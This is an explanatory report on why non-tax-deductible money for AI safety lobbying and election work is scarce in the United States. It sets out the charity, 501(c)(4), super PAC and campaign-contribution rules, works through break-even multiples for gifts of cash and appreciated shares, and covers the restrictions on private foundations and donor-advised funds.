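# The scarcity of non-tax-deductible money for AI safety political work

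## What can non-deductible money pay for that charitable money cannot?

AI safety work aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, partly through technical research and partly through laws and regulation. Donations fund much of this work. In the United States, donors can deduct gifts to charities from their taxable income, but they cannot deduct gifts to lobbying organisations, political committees or candidates, which are therefore called non-deductible money. Donors concerned about AI have built up large sums for research and comparatively little for politics, and some of them argue that a political dollar therefore does more good than a charitable one. Whether they are right depends partly on what each kind of dollar can legally fund.

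Suppose a donor with $10,000 for AI safety is choosing between a research charity, an organisation that lobbies Congress, a super PAC (a committee that spends on elections independently of the candidates) and the campaign of a candidate who wants stricter rules for AI companies.

| Recipient | What the money may buy | Deductible? | Cap on the gift | Donor's name public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research charity, 501(c)(3) | Research, public education, limited lobbying; nothing for or against a candidate | Yes | None | No |
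| Lobbying organisation, 501(c)(4) | Unlimited lobbying, some election work | No | None | Generally no |
| Super PAC | Unlimited election spending, without coordination with candidates | No | None | Yes, above $200 a year |
| Candidate's campaign | Staff, rallies, advertising, whatever the campaign chooses | No | $3,500 per election | Yes, from about $200 in total |

### Where the $10,000 can go

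A 501(c)(3) charity can spend the donor's $10,000 on researchers, computing and publications, but not on helping to elect or defeat a candidate. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022), a briefing by congressional staff, describes this ban as absolute. It covers even candidate ratings based on neutral criteria such as professional competence. A charity that breaks the rule owes a tax of 10 per cent of the prohibited spending and can lose its exempt status, though the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has sometimes spared charities that corrected a small, unintended breach. Charities may still carry out nonpartisan voter education and registration.

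Two churches and two religious non-profits recently tried to loosen the ban in court. The government joined them in asking the court to stop the IRS from enforcing it against the churches, but the court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction on 31 March 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement*). The Treasury has signalled new guidance for houses of worship, but *Religious Organizations and Political Activity* (2026), by the law firm Holtzman Vogel, concludes that the ban therefore still applies in full.

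Charitable money often reaches a research charity through a private foundation or a donor-advised fund. A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its funds from one person, family or company. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor deducts the gift when paying in and recommends grants later. In both cases, someone has already taken a tax deduction on the money, and private foundations face tighter lobbying rules than the research charity does.

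A 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation may lobby without limit, even as its only activity. It may also work on elections so long as that is not its primary activity, and the Joint Committee's staff describe how an organisation might put up to half of its yearly spending into campaigns and claim to comply. Nobody has settled whether "primary" refers to money, staff time or something else. The IRS proposed a clearer list of campaign activities in November 2013, received more than 150,000 comments and dropped that version six months later.

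The organisation does not have to publish its donors' names, and since 2020 it has not had to give them to the IRS either. If it pays for an advertisement urging people to vote for or against a federal candidate, however, it must report the spending above certain thresholds and name anyone who gave at least $200 for that purpose. Donors who give for general purposes stay anonymous, which is why critics call political spending through such organisations "dark money".

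A political action committee, or PAC, raises money to spend on elections. An individual may give an ordinary PAC up to $5,000 a year, and the PAC may give money to candidates. A super PAC may accept gifts of any size from individuals, companies and unions, according to *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers campaign finance law. But it may not give money to candidates or coordinate its messages with them. Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court allowed companies and unions to spend without limit on elections and a lower court, in *SpeechNow v. FEC*, struck down the caps on gifts to groups that spend independently of candidates. The reasoning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns*, is that caps exist to prevent corruption, and that spending a candidate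 does not control poses no such risk.

The FEC lets candidates coordinate with super PACs on paid canvassing, a decision that the Campaign Legal Center's *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025) lists among those it considers damaging. So a super PAC could use the donor's $10,000 to pay people to knock on doors under a plan agreed with the campaign, but it would still have to produce any television advertisement independently.

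Gifts directly to a candidate's campaign are hard money. For the 2025–26 elections, an individual could give a candidate up to $3,500 per election. The primary and the general election count separately, so a donor could give one candidate $7,000 in all, as the law firm Covington's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025) explains. The FEC adjusts the limit for inflation in odd-numbered years.

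Campaigns prize hard money because they control how it is spent. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* quotes the political strategist Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for SecureAI, on the advantage of having money "in house", where the candidate decides the message and whom to hire. An outside group can say something foolish on a candidate's behalf, and the candidate cannot stop it. A super PAC also spends part of its money on its own salaries. A dollar of hard money is therefore more useful to a campaign than a dollar given to an outside group, but hard money is the only kind in the table with a contribution limit.

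On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their candidates, so a party can now pay for as much of a campaign as it likes. This gives donors a partial way around the limits on giving to candidates directly. Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) notes that the limits on individuals did not change. Under the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025), a person could give each national party committee $44,300 a year. But the party chooses which races to fund, and a donor who supports a candidate for her views on AI has little reason to expect the party to choose her race.

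Only US citizens and lawful permanent residents (green card holders) may give to candidates, parties, PACs or super PACs. The FEC's *Foreign nationals* states that the ban on foreign nationals covers all election spending, including independent spending, and that they may not take part in an organisation's decisions about it. A researcher in California on a temporary work visa can therefore donate to a research charity but cannot give any amount to a super PAC. Because the ban concerns elections, it does not by its terms stop her from helping a 501(c)(4) organisation lobby on a bill.

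### Why Congress withholds the deduction

When the donor deducts her $10,000, the government collects less tax from her, which is much like giving the charity a public grant for part of the gift. Congress provides this subsidy for research and education, but mostly not for lobbying or campaigning. The Joint Committee's staff observe that restrictions on political work generally tighten as the tax benefits to an organisation and its donors grow.

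The idea is older than the present statute. In 1930 the appeals judge Learned Hand wrote that the Treasury "stands aside from" political controversies. In 1934 Congress put the limit on charities' lobbying into the tax code.

*Cammarano v. United States* (1959) is the leading case on whether denying a tax deduction for political spending violates freedom of speech. William and Louise Cammarano owned a quarter of a beer wholesaler in Washington State, where a 1948 ballot initiative would have given the state control of all retail sales of beer and wine. Wholesalers paid for advertising against it, and the Cammaranos deducted their share, $886.29, as a business expense. An Arkansas liquor company had similarly deducted $9,252.67 spent against a prohibition measure. The Supreme Court disallowed both deductions. It rejected the dealers' argument that this burdened their speech, because they were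 not being penalised for speaking but only required to pay for it "entirely out of their own pockets", like everyone else. Since paid publicity can shape laws that bind the whole community, the Court reasoned, Congress could decide that everyone should "stand on the same footing" when buying it.

That principle matters for AI policy because it applies to companies too. Congress once let businesses deduct certain lobbying costs, but the Joint Committee's 2022 briefing describes the deduction as disallowed, along with the share of trade association dues that pays for lobbying. An AI company fighting a safety bill therefore can't deduct what it spends, and neither can a donor supporting the bill. The rule makes lobbying more expensive relative to research for anyone choosing between the two, but it gives neither side of the debate an advantage.

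*Cammarano* was about business expenses. *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983) raised the question for charities. Taxation With Representation was a non-profit that promoted its view of the public interest in tax policy. Its predecessors were a 501(c)(3) charity that published a journal and brought lawsuits, and a 501(c)(4) organisation that lobbied. It wanted to do the work of both as one organisation funded by deductible gifts. The IRS refused, and the organisation sued. It argued that the limit on lobbying was an unconstitutional condition on a public benefit, and that Congress had treated it unequally because veterans' groups could lobby freely and still receive deductible gifts.

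The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments. The organisation could still raise deductible money for its other work and lobby through a separate 501(c)(4) organisation, provided that the two were separately incorporated and kept records showing that no deductible gifts paid for substantial lobbying. It had therefore lost only a subsidy, and Congress "has simply chosen not to pay" for its lobbying. Congress could also reasonably reward the veterans for their service. The justices acknowledged that charities might serve their purposes better if they could lobby more, but held that the decision belonged to Congress, which in 1934 had worried that groups would use deductible gifts to lobby for their members' private interests.

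Neither case established that the Constitution requires the rule. Congress may refuse to subsidise lobbying, but the veterans' exception shows that it may also choose to subsidise it. The two decisions also don't address election money. Gifts to candidates and political committees are non-deductible simply because Congress has not listed those recipients among the bodies that can receive deductible charitable gifts.

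The 1983 opinion also clearly separates an organisation's tax from its donors' tax, a distinction that donors easily miss. Both of the older bodies were exempt from federal income tax, but only gifts to the charity were deductible. A 501(c)(4) organisation likewise pays no income tax on the gifts it receives, but a donor who gives it $10,000 still owes income tax on that money. The IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations* confirms that such gifts generally do not count as charitable contributions, with exceptions for volunteer fire companies and certain war veterans' organisations. Political committees also pay no tax on the contributions they receive, and their donors cannot deduct them. Reporters can miss the distinction too, and Transformer had to correct its article on hard money after wrongly reporting that campaign gifts could help a donor avoid tax.

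### What charities may do in politics

501(c)(3) charities may lobby within limits, and much of what most people would call advocacy does not legally count as lobbying. People in AI safety often use "501(c)(3)" as shorthand for research and "501(c)(4)" for advocacy, but the law does not divide the organizations that way.

For tax purposes, lobbying means trying to influence legislation by contacting legislators or their staff, or by urging the public to contact them. According to the Joint Committee, a charity can publish a nonpartisan analysis of an AI bill without using up any of its lobbying limit, as long as it does not call for the bill to be passed or rejected. It can also press executive branch officials over a regulation and take public positions on policy, so it can tell the public that advanced AI is dangerous. But near an election, the IRS may judge from all the circumstances that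 a charity has intervened in the campaign if its statement names a candidate, mentions voting, or takes up an issue that divides the candidates.

A charity has a choice of two yardsticks for the lobbying itself. By default the tax code requires that "no substantial part" of its activities be lobbying, and no fixed percentage settles what is substantial. One court found that 16 to 20 per cent of spending was too much in the case before it, another found that under 5 per cent of activities was acceptable, and a third refused to decide by percentages. Most public charities other than churches can instead opt for a formula based on their yearly spending on their mission:

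- 20 per cent of the first $500,000
- 15 per cent of the next $500,000
- 10 per cent of the next $500,000
- 5 per cent of everything above that, up to a total of $1 million

No more than a quarter of the total may go on urging the public to contact legislators.

Under this formula, a charity that spends $1 million a year may spend up to $175,000 of it on lobbying, and one that spends $5 million may spend up to $400,000. The ceiling reaches its maximum of $1 million when yearly spending reaches $17 million, so a charity with a budget of $40 million can devote at most 2.5 per cent of it to lobbying. Congress set these amounts in 1976 and has not adjusted them for inflation, so their real value has fallen. A charity that exceeds its ceiling owes a tax of 25 per cent of the excess, and one that normally exceeds it by more than half loses its exemption.

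Many small charities can therefore do more lobbying with deductible money than the shorthand suggests. The donor loses her deduction if she earmarks the $10,000 for lobbying. If she gives it for general purposes to a charity that is below its lobbying ceiling, she keeps the deduction, and the charity may choose to spend the money on lobbying. Lobbying beyond that ceiling and any support for a candidate require non-deductible money.

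## How much more does a gift cost the donor without a deduction?

A donor who chooses non-deductible money gives up a tax saving. How much she gives up depends on her income, on her other gifts that year, and above all on whether she gives cash or shares. For a cash gift to a 501(c)(3) charity,

cost to the donor = X − (X − floor) × rate

Here X is the gift, the floor is the part of it she cannot deduct, and the rate is the tax she saves on each dollar she can deduct. Giving X to a 501(c)(4) organisation or a super PAC costs her the full X, so the break-even multiple for cash is X divided by the cost of the charitable gift. For example, if giving $100 to a charity costs her $65, she could give $65 to a lobbying organisation at the same cost, and the organisation would have to do about 1.54 times as much good with each dollar to match the charity.

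### Cash

The current floor and top rate come from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax law of July 2025. They apply to people who itemise, meaning that they list their deductions individually instead of taking the flat standard deduction. Since January 2026 these donors can deduct only the part of their giving that exceeds 0.5 per cent of adjusted gross income (roughly, income before deductions). The law also limits the saving to 35 cents per dollar for people whose top tax rate is 37 per cent. Kraschel and York (2025) explain in *Changes to Charitable Giving Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* that these taxpayers reduce their itemised deductions by 2/37. A deduction of $100,000 becomes about $94,594, which saves the donor $35,000 in tax at the 37 per cent rate.

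Suppose a donor with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a research charity and nothing else that year. Her floor is $25,000, so she deducts $975,000 and saves 35 per cent of it, or $341,250. The gift costs her $658,750, and the break-even multiple is about 1.52. At this rate, the multiple cannot exceed 1.54, however much cash she gives. Under the old rules, which had no floor and saved her 37 cents per dollar, it was 1.59, so the 2025 law slightly reduced the tax advantage of giving to charity.

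The floor matters more for smaller gifts. Someone who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 to charity is exactly at her floor, so she deducts nothing. A lobbying organisation then needs to do only as much good per dollar as the charity to be an equally good use of her money, a multiple of 1. If she gave $30,000, the multiple would be 1.21, and at $150,000 it would be 1.46.

That result holds only if the $15,000 is all she gives to charity that year, because the floor applies to the year's gifts combined, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New Limitations on Charitable Deductions Take Effect in 2026*. If she has already given $100,000 to her old university, those gifts exceed the floor, so another $15,000 to an AI safety charity costs her only $9,750 and her multiple for that gift is the full 1.54. For regular givers, it therefore usually makes more sense to compare a political gift with the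 next charitable dollar than with the first.

A donor can also bunch several years' giving into one. Four yearly gifts of $15,000 would get the $3 million earner no deduction, but a single gift of $60,000 would save her $15,750 in tax. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, suggests paying such a sum into a donor-advised fund and spreading the grants over later years. Someone who wants to fund both research and elections can give to charity in odd years and to campaigns in even ones, and lose less to the floor than if she gave to both every year.

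Kraschel and York estimate that nearly 86 per cent of taxpayers will take the standard deduction in 2026 instead of itemising. CharityWatch puts that deduction at $16,100 for a single person and $32,200 for a couple. A small deduction for people who do not itemise, introduced during the pandemic, expired after 2021, and from 2022 to 2025 they could deduct nothing for their gifts. They can now deduct up to $1,000, or $2,000 for a couple, on top of the standard deduction. According to Taft's *Charitable Giving After the OBBBA*, this covers only cash paid directly to public charities, not gifts of shares or payments into donor-advised funds. A single donor with a top rate of 24 per cent saves $240 on her first $1,000 and nothing on the rest, so a $10,000 gift costs her $9,760. Without the deduction it would cost 1.02 times as much.

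A large gift may make itemising worthwhile, but part of it only replaces the standard deduction the donor gives up. Suppose this donor earns $200,000, pays $10,000 in deductible state taxes and gives $20,000 to charity. After the $1,000 floor she can itemise $29,000, which is $12,900 more than the standard deduction. This saves her about $3,100 in tax, so the same gift without a deduction would cost her 1.18 times as much. For most people on ordinary salaries, then, the tax cost of choosing politics over charity is small or nil.

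State income taxes can raise the multiple. If a top earner's state also lets her deduct the gift, saving her another 9 cents per dollar, a charitable dollar costs her 56 cents and a non-deductible dollar costs about 1.79 times as much.

### Shares that have gone up in value

Many people with money to give for AI safety hold it as shares in AI companies, which may have cost them almost nothing. An investor who sells shares owes tax on the gain, which is the sale price minus her basis (broadly, what she paid). For top earners, the federal rate on gains from shares held for more than a year is 23.8 per cent.

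Ignoring the floor, the income ceilings and state tax, an owner who sold $100,000 of such shares with a basis of zero for her own use would keep $76,200. She gives up that amount if she donates the shares instead.

If she gives the shares to a charity, nobody pays the gains tax, and she still deducts the full $100,000, which saves her $35,000. The gift then costs her $41,200. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress' Ire* calls this a "double benefit" and reports that it worries several members of Congress, since the founders of Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to give away large amounts of stock. In *Don't Sell Stock to Donate*, a blog post that recommends the practice, jefftk (2025) finds it bizarre that the donor may deduct gains she has never paid tax on.

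If she gives the shares to a 501(c)(4) organisation, she again avoids the gains tax but gets no deduction, so her cost is $76,200. Giving them to a candidate or super PAC costs her the most. The U.S. Code's *Transfer of appreciated property to political organization* treats her as having sold the shares on the day she gives them. She therefore owes $23,800 in tax on top of the $76,200, so each dollar she gives costs her a dollar.

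More generally, a dollar delivered costs her 1 − ag − r at a charity, 1 − ag at a 501(c)(4) organisation and 1 at a political committee, where g is the gains tax rate, a is the share of the stock's value that is gain, and r is the rate at which she deducts.

| What she gives | Cost per dollar to a charity | Cost per dollar to a 501(c)(4) organisation | Cost per dollar to a candidate or super PAC | Break-even multiples |
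|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 65 cents | $1 | $1 | 1.54 for both |
| Shares, half of the value is gain | 53 cents | 88 cents | $1 | 1.66 and 1.88 |
| Shares, all of the value is gain | 41 cents | 76 cents | $1 | 1.85 and 2.43 |

At a personal cost of $41,200, the owner of zero-basis shares can give $100,000 to a research charity, about $54,000 to a lobbying organisation or $41,200 to a super PAC. To justify the same personal cost, the super PAC must therefore do about 1.31 times as much good per dollar as the lobbying organisation. This gap does not exist for cash gifts, and state taxes on gains widen it for shares. In one of jefftk's examples, a San Francisco couple with $200,000 of other income would pay $2,810 in state and federal tax on a $10,000 gain. If their shares had a basis of zero, giving $10,000 of them to a 501(c)(4) organisation would cost the couple $7,190.

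These figures assume that the donor would otherwise sell her shares. Some rich people never sell, because the gains tax disappears when they die, as the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Issues Relating to Charitable Contributions and Organizations* (2026) notes. Someone who planned to hold her shares until death saves no gains tax by giving them away. Each dollar of shares therefore costs her the same as a dollar of cash would, 65 cents if she gives it to a charity and a full dollar if she gives it to a 501(c)(4) organisation. Giving the shares to a super PAC would cost her more than giving cash, nearly $1.24 per dollar, because it would trigger a tax that she had expected never to pay.

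The income ceilings matter even more for people whose wealth is much larger than their salary. According to the Congressional Research Service, a donor may deduct shares given to a public charity only up to 30 per cent of her income in a year (the ceiling for cash is 60 per cent), though she can carry the excess forward for five more years. An AI company employee who earns $500,000 and gives away $5 million of stock could deduct roughly $150,000 a year for six years, or $900,000. She gets no deduction for the other $4.1 million, so on that part a charity and a 501(c)(4) organisation cost her the same, and a super PAC's multiple is 1.31 instead of 2.43. For the largest gifts of stock, then, the tax advantage of charity over lobbying can mostly disappear. She no longer has this choice for stock she has already pledged to charity.

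### When the 501(c)(4) organisation owes tax itself

A 501(c)(4) organisation that receives shares takes over the donor's basis, so when it sells them, the whole gain counts as its investment income. It normally owes no tax on such income, but the U.S. Code's *Political organizations* makes an exception in section 527(f) for organisations that also spend on elections. They owe tax on the smaller of their net investment income and their election spending for the year. Lobbying on bills does not count as election spending, but trying to influence appointments to public office does, so a campaign against a nominee to run a federal agency would count.

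The rate has changed, so older advice can mislead. Colvin (2004), a tax lawyer, used the same example of $100,000 in zero-basis stock, given to an imaginary group. If the group sold the shares and spent at least $100,000 on elections in the same year, it owed 35 per cent in tax and kept $65,000. If the donor sold first and paid the 15 per cent gains tax then in force, the group received $85,000, so Colvin recommended that the donor sell. Arnold & Porter's *Donations of Appreciated Stock to Social Welfare and Political Organizations* (2016) also gave the group's rate as 35 per cent, which was still correct at the time. A commenter on the forum version of *Don't Sell Stock to Donate* repeated that figure and concluded that paying this tax is worse than having the donor sell.

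The statute applies the highest corporate rate rather than a fixed percentage, and that rate fell from 35 to 21 per cent in 2018. An organisation that sells $100,000 of zero-basis shares and spends $100,000 on elections in the same year now keeps $79,000 after tax. A donor who pays 23.8 per cent on the gain would have $76,200 to give if she sold the shares herself, so giving the shares is slightly better. A donor who pays 15 per cent would have $85,000, so selling first and giving the cash is better.

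The tax removes nearly all of the advantage of using a 501(c)(4) organisation for election work. The top-rate donor gives up $76,200 to deliver $79,000, or about 96 cents per dollar, which is 2.34 times the cost of a deductible gift rather than 1.85 times. An organisation can avoid the tax by selling the shares in one year and spending on elections in another, as both Colvin and Arnold & Porter advise. Paying for the election work with other donors' cash does not avoid the tax, because it depends on the totals for the year. An organisation that sells $1 million of zero-basis shares and spends $200,000 from any source on elections in the same year owes $42,000. It can also run a separate political fund that raises its own money, because the law taxes such a fund as a separate organisation.

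A group that receives AI company shares in an election year can sell them at once and stay out of that year's races, or sell them, take part in the races and pay up to 21 per cent in tax. It can also wait until the following year to sell, but the price may fall first. A group that only lobbies doesn't have these problems.

Colvin's other worry, gift tax, has been resolved. In 2004 lawyers disagreed about whether a gift of more than $11,000 to a 501(c)(4) organisation incurred gift tax, at rates of up to 48 per cent. Gifts to political organisations were exempt, which led some donors to prefer them. Adler & Colvin's *PATH Act Provides Certainty Regarding Gifts* (2016) reports that a law of 18 December 2015 settled the matter, and the U.S. Code now exempts gifts to 501(c)(4) organisations for their own use.

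The biggest known user of these rules is Barre Seid, a Chicago businessman who gave an entire company to the Marble Freedom Trust, a 501(c)(4) organisation run by the conservative activist Leonard Leo. A few months later, the trust sold the shares for more than $1.6 billion. Rosenthal, in *Congress Could End Tax Breaks for Gifts to Non-Profits with Political Agendas*, calculates that if Seid had sold the shares himself, he would have owed close to $400 million in federal income tax, leaving about $1.2 billion to give.

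Seid got no deduction, but one might not have been worth much on a gift that large. Deductions for shares given to a public charity are capped at 30 per cent of income, so a donor would need an income of nearly $900 million in each of six years to deduct $1.6 billion. Rosenthal proposes that Congress treat gifts of shares to 501(c)(4) organisations as sales, as it already does for political committees, or else apply gift tax to both. Treating the gifts as sales would raise the multiple for lobbying organisations from 1.85 to 2.43.

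### Employer matching

Some employers match their employees' gifts to charity, but usually not gifts to lobbying groups or campaigns. With a 1:1 match, the charity receives two dollars for each dollar the employee gives, which halves the employee's cost per dollar delivered and doubles every multiple. A 3:1 match quadruples the multiples. The AI company Anthropic has offered employees both 1:1 and 3:1 matches on gifts of their equity.

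| Break-even multiple for a top earner | No match | 1:1 match | 3:1 match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash, to any political recipient | 1.54 | 3.08 | 6.15 |
| Zero-basis shares, to a 501(c)(4) organisation | 1.85 | 3.70 | 7.40 |
| Zero-basis shares, to a candidate or super PAC | 2.43 | 4.85 | 9.71 |

A generous match thus raises the multiple far more than the deduction does. It also helps donors who get no benefit from the deduction. An employee who takes the standard deduction has a multiple of about 1 without a match and about 4 with a 3:1 match. But employers cap their matches, and each dollar she gives beyond the cap has the lower multiple. The table's multiples also include all of the employer's money, so they are too high if the company would have given the same sum to similar charities anyway.

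### How strongly donors respond to the price

The tax price of giving is what a donor pays, after tax savings, for each dollar the recipient gets. Economists measure how donors respond to it as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in giving for each 1 per cent change in the price. A donor with an elasticity of −1 always spends the same amount of her own money, however much the recipient gets. She may, for example, have decided that her gifts should cost her a tenth of her income after tax savings. A donor with an elasticity closer to zero spends more of her own money when she loses a deduction, so the recipient loses less.

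The Congressional Research Service reviewed studies that account for donors shifting gifts between years to get a better tax rate. The studies' estimates of the price elasticity of giving range from close to 0 to −1.2, and the reviewers settle on about −0.5. For the top earner giving cash, losing the deduction raises the cost of giving a dollar from 65 cents to a dollar, or by 54 per cent. At an elasticity of −0.5, she would give the recipient about 19 per cent less but spend about 24 per cent more of her own money. At −1.2, she would give the recipient about 40 per cent less.

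A newer study, *Tax Incentives for Charitable Giving* (Han, Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2024), found some donors who respond more strongly. It used the 2017 tax law as a natural experiment. That law nearly doubled the standard deduction, from $12,700 to $24,000 for a couple, and about a fifth of taxpayers stopped itemising as a result. They lost their federal tax incentive to give even if their incomes and tax rates had barely changed. This avoids a problem in earlier work, where a donor's tax rate usually changed with her income, which also affects giving.

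The researchers followed 4,232 people in a long-running national survey, which records gifts whether or not the giver itemises. They compared the 882 people they expected to stop itemising with everyone else. Giving fell by $366 a year for each person expected to stop, and by an estimated $880 for each person who actually did. They attribute about a fifth of the drop to people who had hurried to give before the law took effect. After correcting for that, they estimate a price elasticity of about 0.6 in absolute value for the average donor. Among people for whom the law raised the price of giving without leaving them much better off, it was over 2. With an elasticity of 2, losing a 35 per cent deduction would cut giving by 58 per cent.

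The estimates differ widely, and according to the study, more than 100 papers have produced "nothing resembling consensus". The study suggests that donors differ too. In its data, gifts to religious congregations hardly changed, and almost all of the fall came in gifts to other charities. That fits the idea that people strongly attached to a cause care less about its tax price, though habitual weekly giving to a church may not resemble a decision to fund a lobbying group.

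It is doubtful how well these findings apply to rich AI safety donors, because the average person in the survey earned $92,762 and gave $1,670 a year, and the sample contains few very rich people. The history of the top tax rate is more directly relevant to them, though it is a crude guide. When Congress cut the rate from 70 to 50 per cent in 1981, the price of giving cash rose by 67 per cent for people in the top bracket, more than it rises for a top earner who forgoes the deduction today. Yet the Congressional Research Service finds that total giving stayed fairly stable as a share of the economy. There is no sign of a collapse, but this is weak evidence because a national total could hide a fall among the richest donors.

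A larger problem is that these studies measure how much people give when giving becomes more expensive, not how donors choose between two recipients when only one is deductible. A committed donor may have already decided how much to give up in total and be asking only where it will do the most good. That total might not respond to tax at all, but a modest difference in cost could lead her to give all of it to a charity instead of a lobbying organisation.

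### How much of the shortage tax could explain

For such a donor, the tax rules change the decision only if she believes that a political dollar does more good than a charitable one, but by less than her cost multiple. If her estimate is below that range, she would choose the charity under any tax rules, and if it is above, she should choose politics despite the lost deduction. For a top earner giving cash, the range is 1 to 1.54 times as much good. If she gives zero-basis shares, the upper limit rises to 1.85 for a 501(c)(4) organisation and 2.43 for a super PAC. Some donor advisers estimate that political gifts do several times as much good as charitable ones, which is well above all of these limits.

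If every top earner gave only zero-basis shares and split her giving so that research and super PACs each cost her the same amount after tax, research would receive $2.43 for every dollar that went to super PACs. A much larger gap would need another cause, such as a belief that politics does less good, rules that restrict the institutions holding the money, or habit.

Tax is an especially poor explanation for the lack of hard money. A donor who gives a candidate the $7,000 maximum loses a deduction worth at most $2,450 in federal tax. People who take the standard deduction lose almost nothing, and they could also give to campaigns. Employer matching is the only financial incentive discussed here that is large enough to outweigh a belief that political gifts do several times more good than deductible ones, and it depends on company policy, not the tax code.

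## Why can the largest pools of safety money not simply fund politics?

Losing the deduction makes a political gift more expensive, but an individual can still choose to make one. Institutions often can't, because money in a private foundation, a donor-advised fund or a charity comes with limits on political spending. Other AI safety money is still in private hands or in 501(c)(4) organisations that funders set up themselves, and the law mostly lets those funders decide whether to spend it on politics.

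| Who holds the money | Can it pay a 501(c)(4) organisation to lobby? | Can it support a candidate? |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | No, though it can pay for the organisation's research and public education | No |
| Donor-advised fund | Not under the IRS's draft rules, and some funds refuse 501(c)(4) organisations altogether | No |
| Grant-making public charity | Yes, within its own lobbying limit | No |
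| A funder's own 501(c)(4) arm | Yes, without limit | Yes, through independent spending, as a secondary activity |
| US citizen or green card holder | Yes | Yes |
| Any other foreign national | Yes | No |

### Private foundations

A private foundation owes tax on whatever it spends on lobbying or election campaigns, at rates so high that they amount in practice to a ban. The IRS counts both contacting legislators and urging the public to contact them as lobbying, but exempts nonpartisan research. The initial tax is 20 per cent of the spending, according to the IRS, with another 100 per cent due if the foundation does not correct the mistake in time. A foundation that paid a 501(c)(4) organisation $1 million to lobby would therefore owe $200,000 at first, and $1 million more if it left the matter uncorrected. A manager who wilfully approved the grant could personally owe $10,000, and up to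 $20,000 more for refusing to help correct it.

A foundation may still pay for a 501(c)(4) organisation's other work if it follows a procedure called expenditure responsibility. Alliance for Justice, an association that advises non-profits on advocacy, sets out the steps in its guide *How to Fund a 501(c)(4)* (2021). The foundation first looks into the organisation's record and leadership, then signs an agreement that rules out lobbying, voter registration and partisan work and requires the organisation to repay any misused money. Afterwards it collects a report on the spending and lists the grant in its own tax return. Many foundations have preferred to avoid this procedure by giving only to charities.

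The procedure is a burden, but it can help a lobbying organisation more than the restrictions suggest. Suppose an organisation spends $2 million a year, including $1.2 million on research and public education. A foundation could pay the $1.2 million, and the organisation could then use every dollar from individual donors for lobbying.

Foundations can more easily support lobbying by funding charities that do some of it. Alliance for Justice's *How Can Foundations Support Policy Change* explains that a foundation may give a public charity general support, and owes no tax if the charity decides to spend the money on lobbying. It may also fund a particular project, up to the amount of its non-lobbying budget. If a project costs $500,000, including $100,000 of lobbying, the foundation can give $400,000. Yet many foundations ban lobbying in their grant letters to charities, even though federal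 tax law does not require the ban.

AI safety groups could lobby more by this route than they have. *Stop donating to AI safety research* (2026), a post on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where donations do the most good, urges donors to switch from research charities to lobbying organisations. It reports that the biggest AI safety 501(c)(4) organisation spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025. Under the formula that most charities can choose, a single charity with a yearly budget of $3.2 million could legally spend that much on lobbying. According to the post, two research charities, FAR.AI and MATS, each received $30 million or more that year. The ban on foundation lobbying therefore can't fully explain why so little lobbying took place, although a charity full of machine learning researchers may have neither the staff nor the wish to lobby.

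### Donor-advised funds

A donor-advised fund belongs to the charity that runs it, the sponsor. Under a 2006 law, the sponsor owes a 20 per cent tax if it pays money from the fund to an individual. It owes the same tax on a grant to an organisation that is not a public charity, unless the grant has a charitable purpose and the sponsor follows the expenditure responsibility procedure. The law therefore allows a donor-advised fund to pay a 501(c)(4) organisation for, say, a study of AI accidents.

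Section 4966 does not specify whether lobbying can be a charitable purpose. The IRS's *Taxes on Taxable Distributions From Donor Advised Funds Under Section 4966* (2023), a set of draft regulations, would establish that neither lobbying nor campaigning can be. The IRS reasons that donors could otherwise get around the rules on deductions. The draft would also treat a chain of grants as a single grant if someone planned it to evade the law. For example, a donor could not have her fund pay a charity that had agreed to pass the money to an individual she had picked. Presumably the same would apply if the charity had agreed to pass it to a lobbying organisation.

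The government had not finalized these rules as of May 2026, according to the Council on Foundations' *Taxes on Taxable Distributions from Donor Advised Funds under Section 4966*. Sponsors may rely on the draft in the meantime.

Some sponsors are stricter than the law. Fidelity Charitable's *Grant review and due diligence process* limits grants to public charities, so a donor there can't fund even a 501(c)(4) organisation's research. The policy may have failed at least once, because the Washington Examiner's *Major charity raises legal questions by funding pro-Harris dark money operation* describes a payment from Fidelity's charity to a 501(c)(4) organisation. A spokesperson replied that grants could not be used for lobbying or political activity, but did not directly address the payment.

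Sponsors can also refuse to give to a particular charity. In 2026 Schwab, Fidelity and Vanguard stopped their donor-advised funds from giving to the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights charity, as Financial Planning's *SPLC controversy underscores key limitation of donor-advised funds* reports. A grand jury had indicted the charity for fraud and other offences, and it had pleaded not guilty. A donor who wants to support controversial advocacy runs the risk that her sponsor will refuse.

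Donor-advised money still reaches charities that lobby. *Are Donor-Advised Funds Facilitating Opaque Giving to Politically Engaged Charities?* (Flannery and Mittendorf, 2025) found that these funds support politically engaged charities at about 1.7 times the rate of other sources. The study counted charities as politically engaged if they lobbied or had ties to organisations active in campaigns. It covers donors in general, and AI safety donors may behave differently, but it suggests that people with donor-advised funds do not avoid politics.

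A sponsor such as a community foundation can do more with its own money than with its donors' accounts. According to Alliance for Justice, the sponsor may pay a 501(c)(4) organisation to lobby, and the grant counts towards the sponsor's own lobbying limit. Under the formula, that limit is at most $1 million a year for the entire foundation, however many donors want to use it.

### Coefficient Giving

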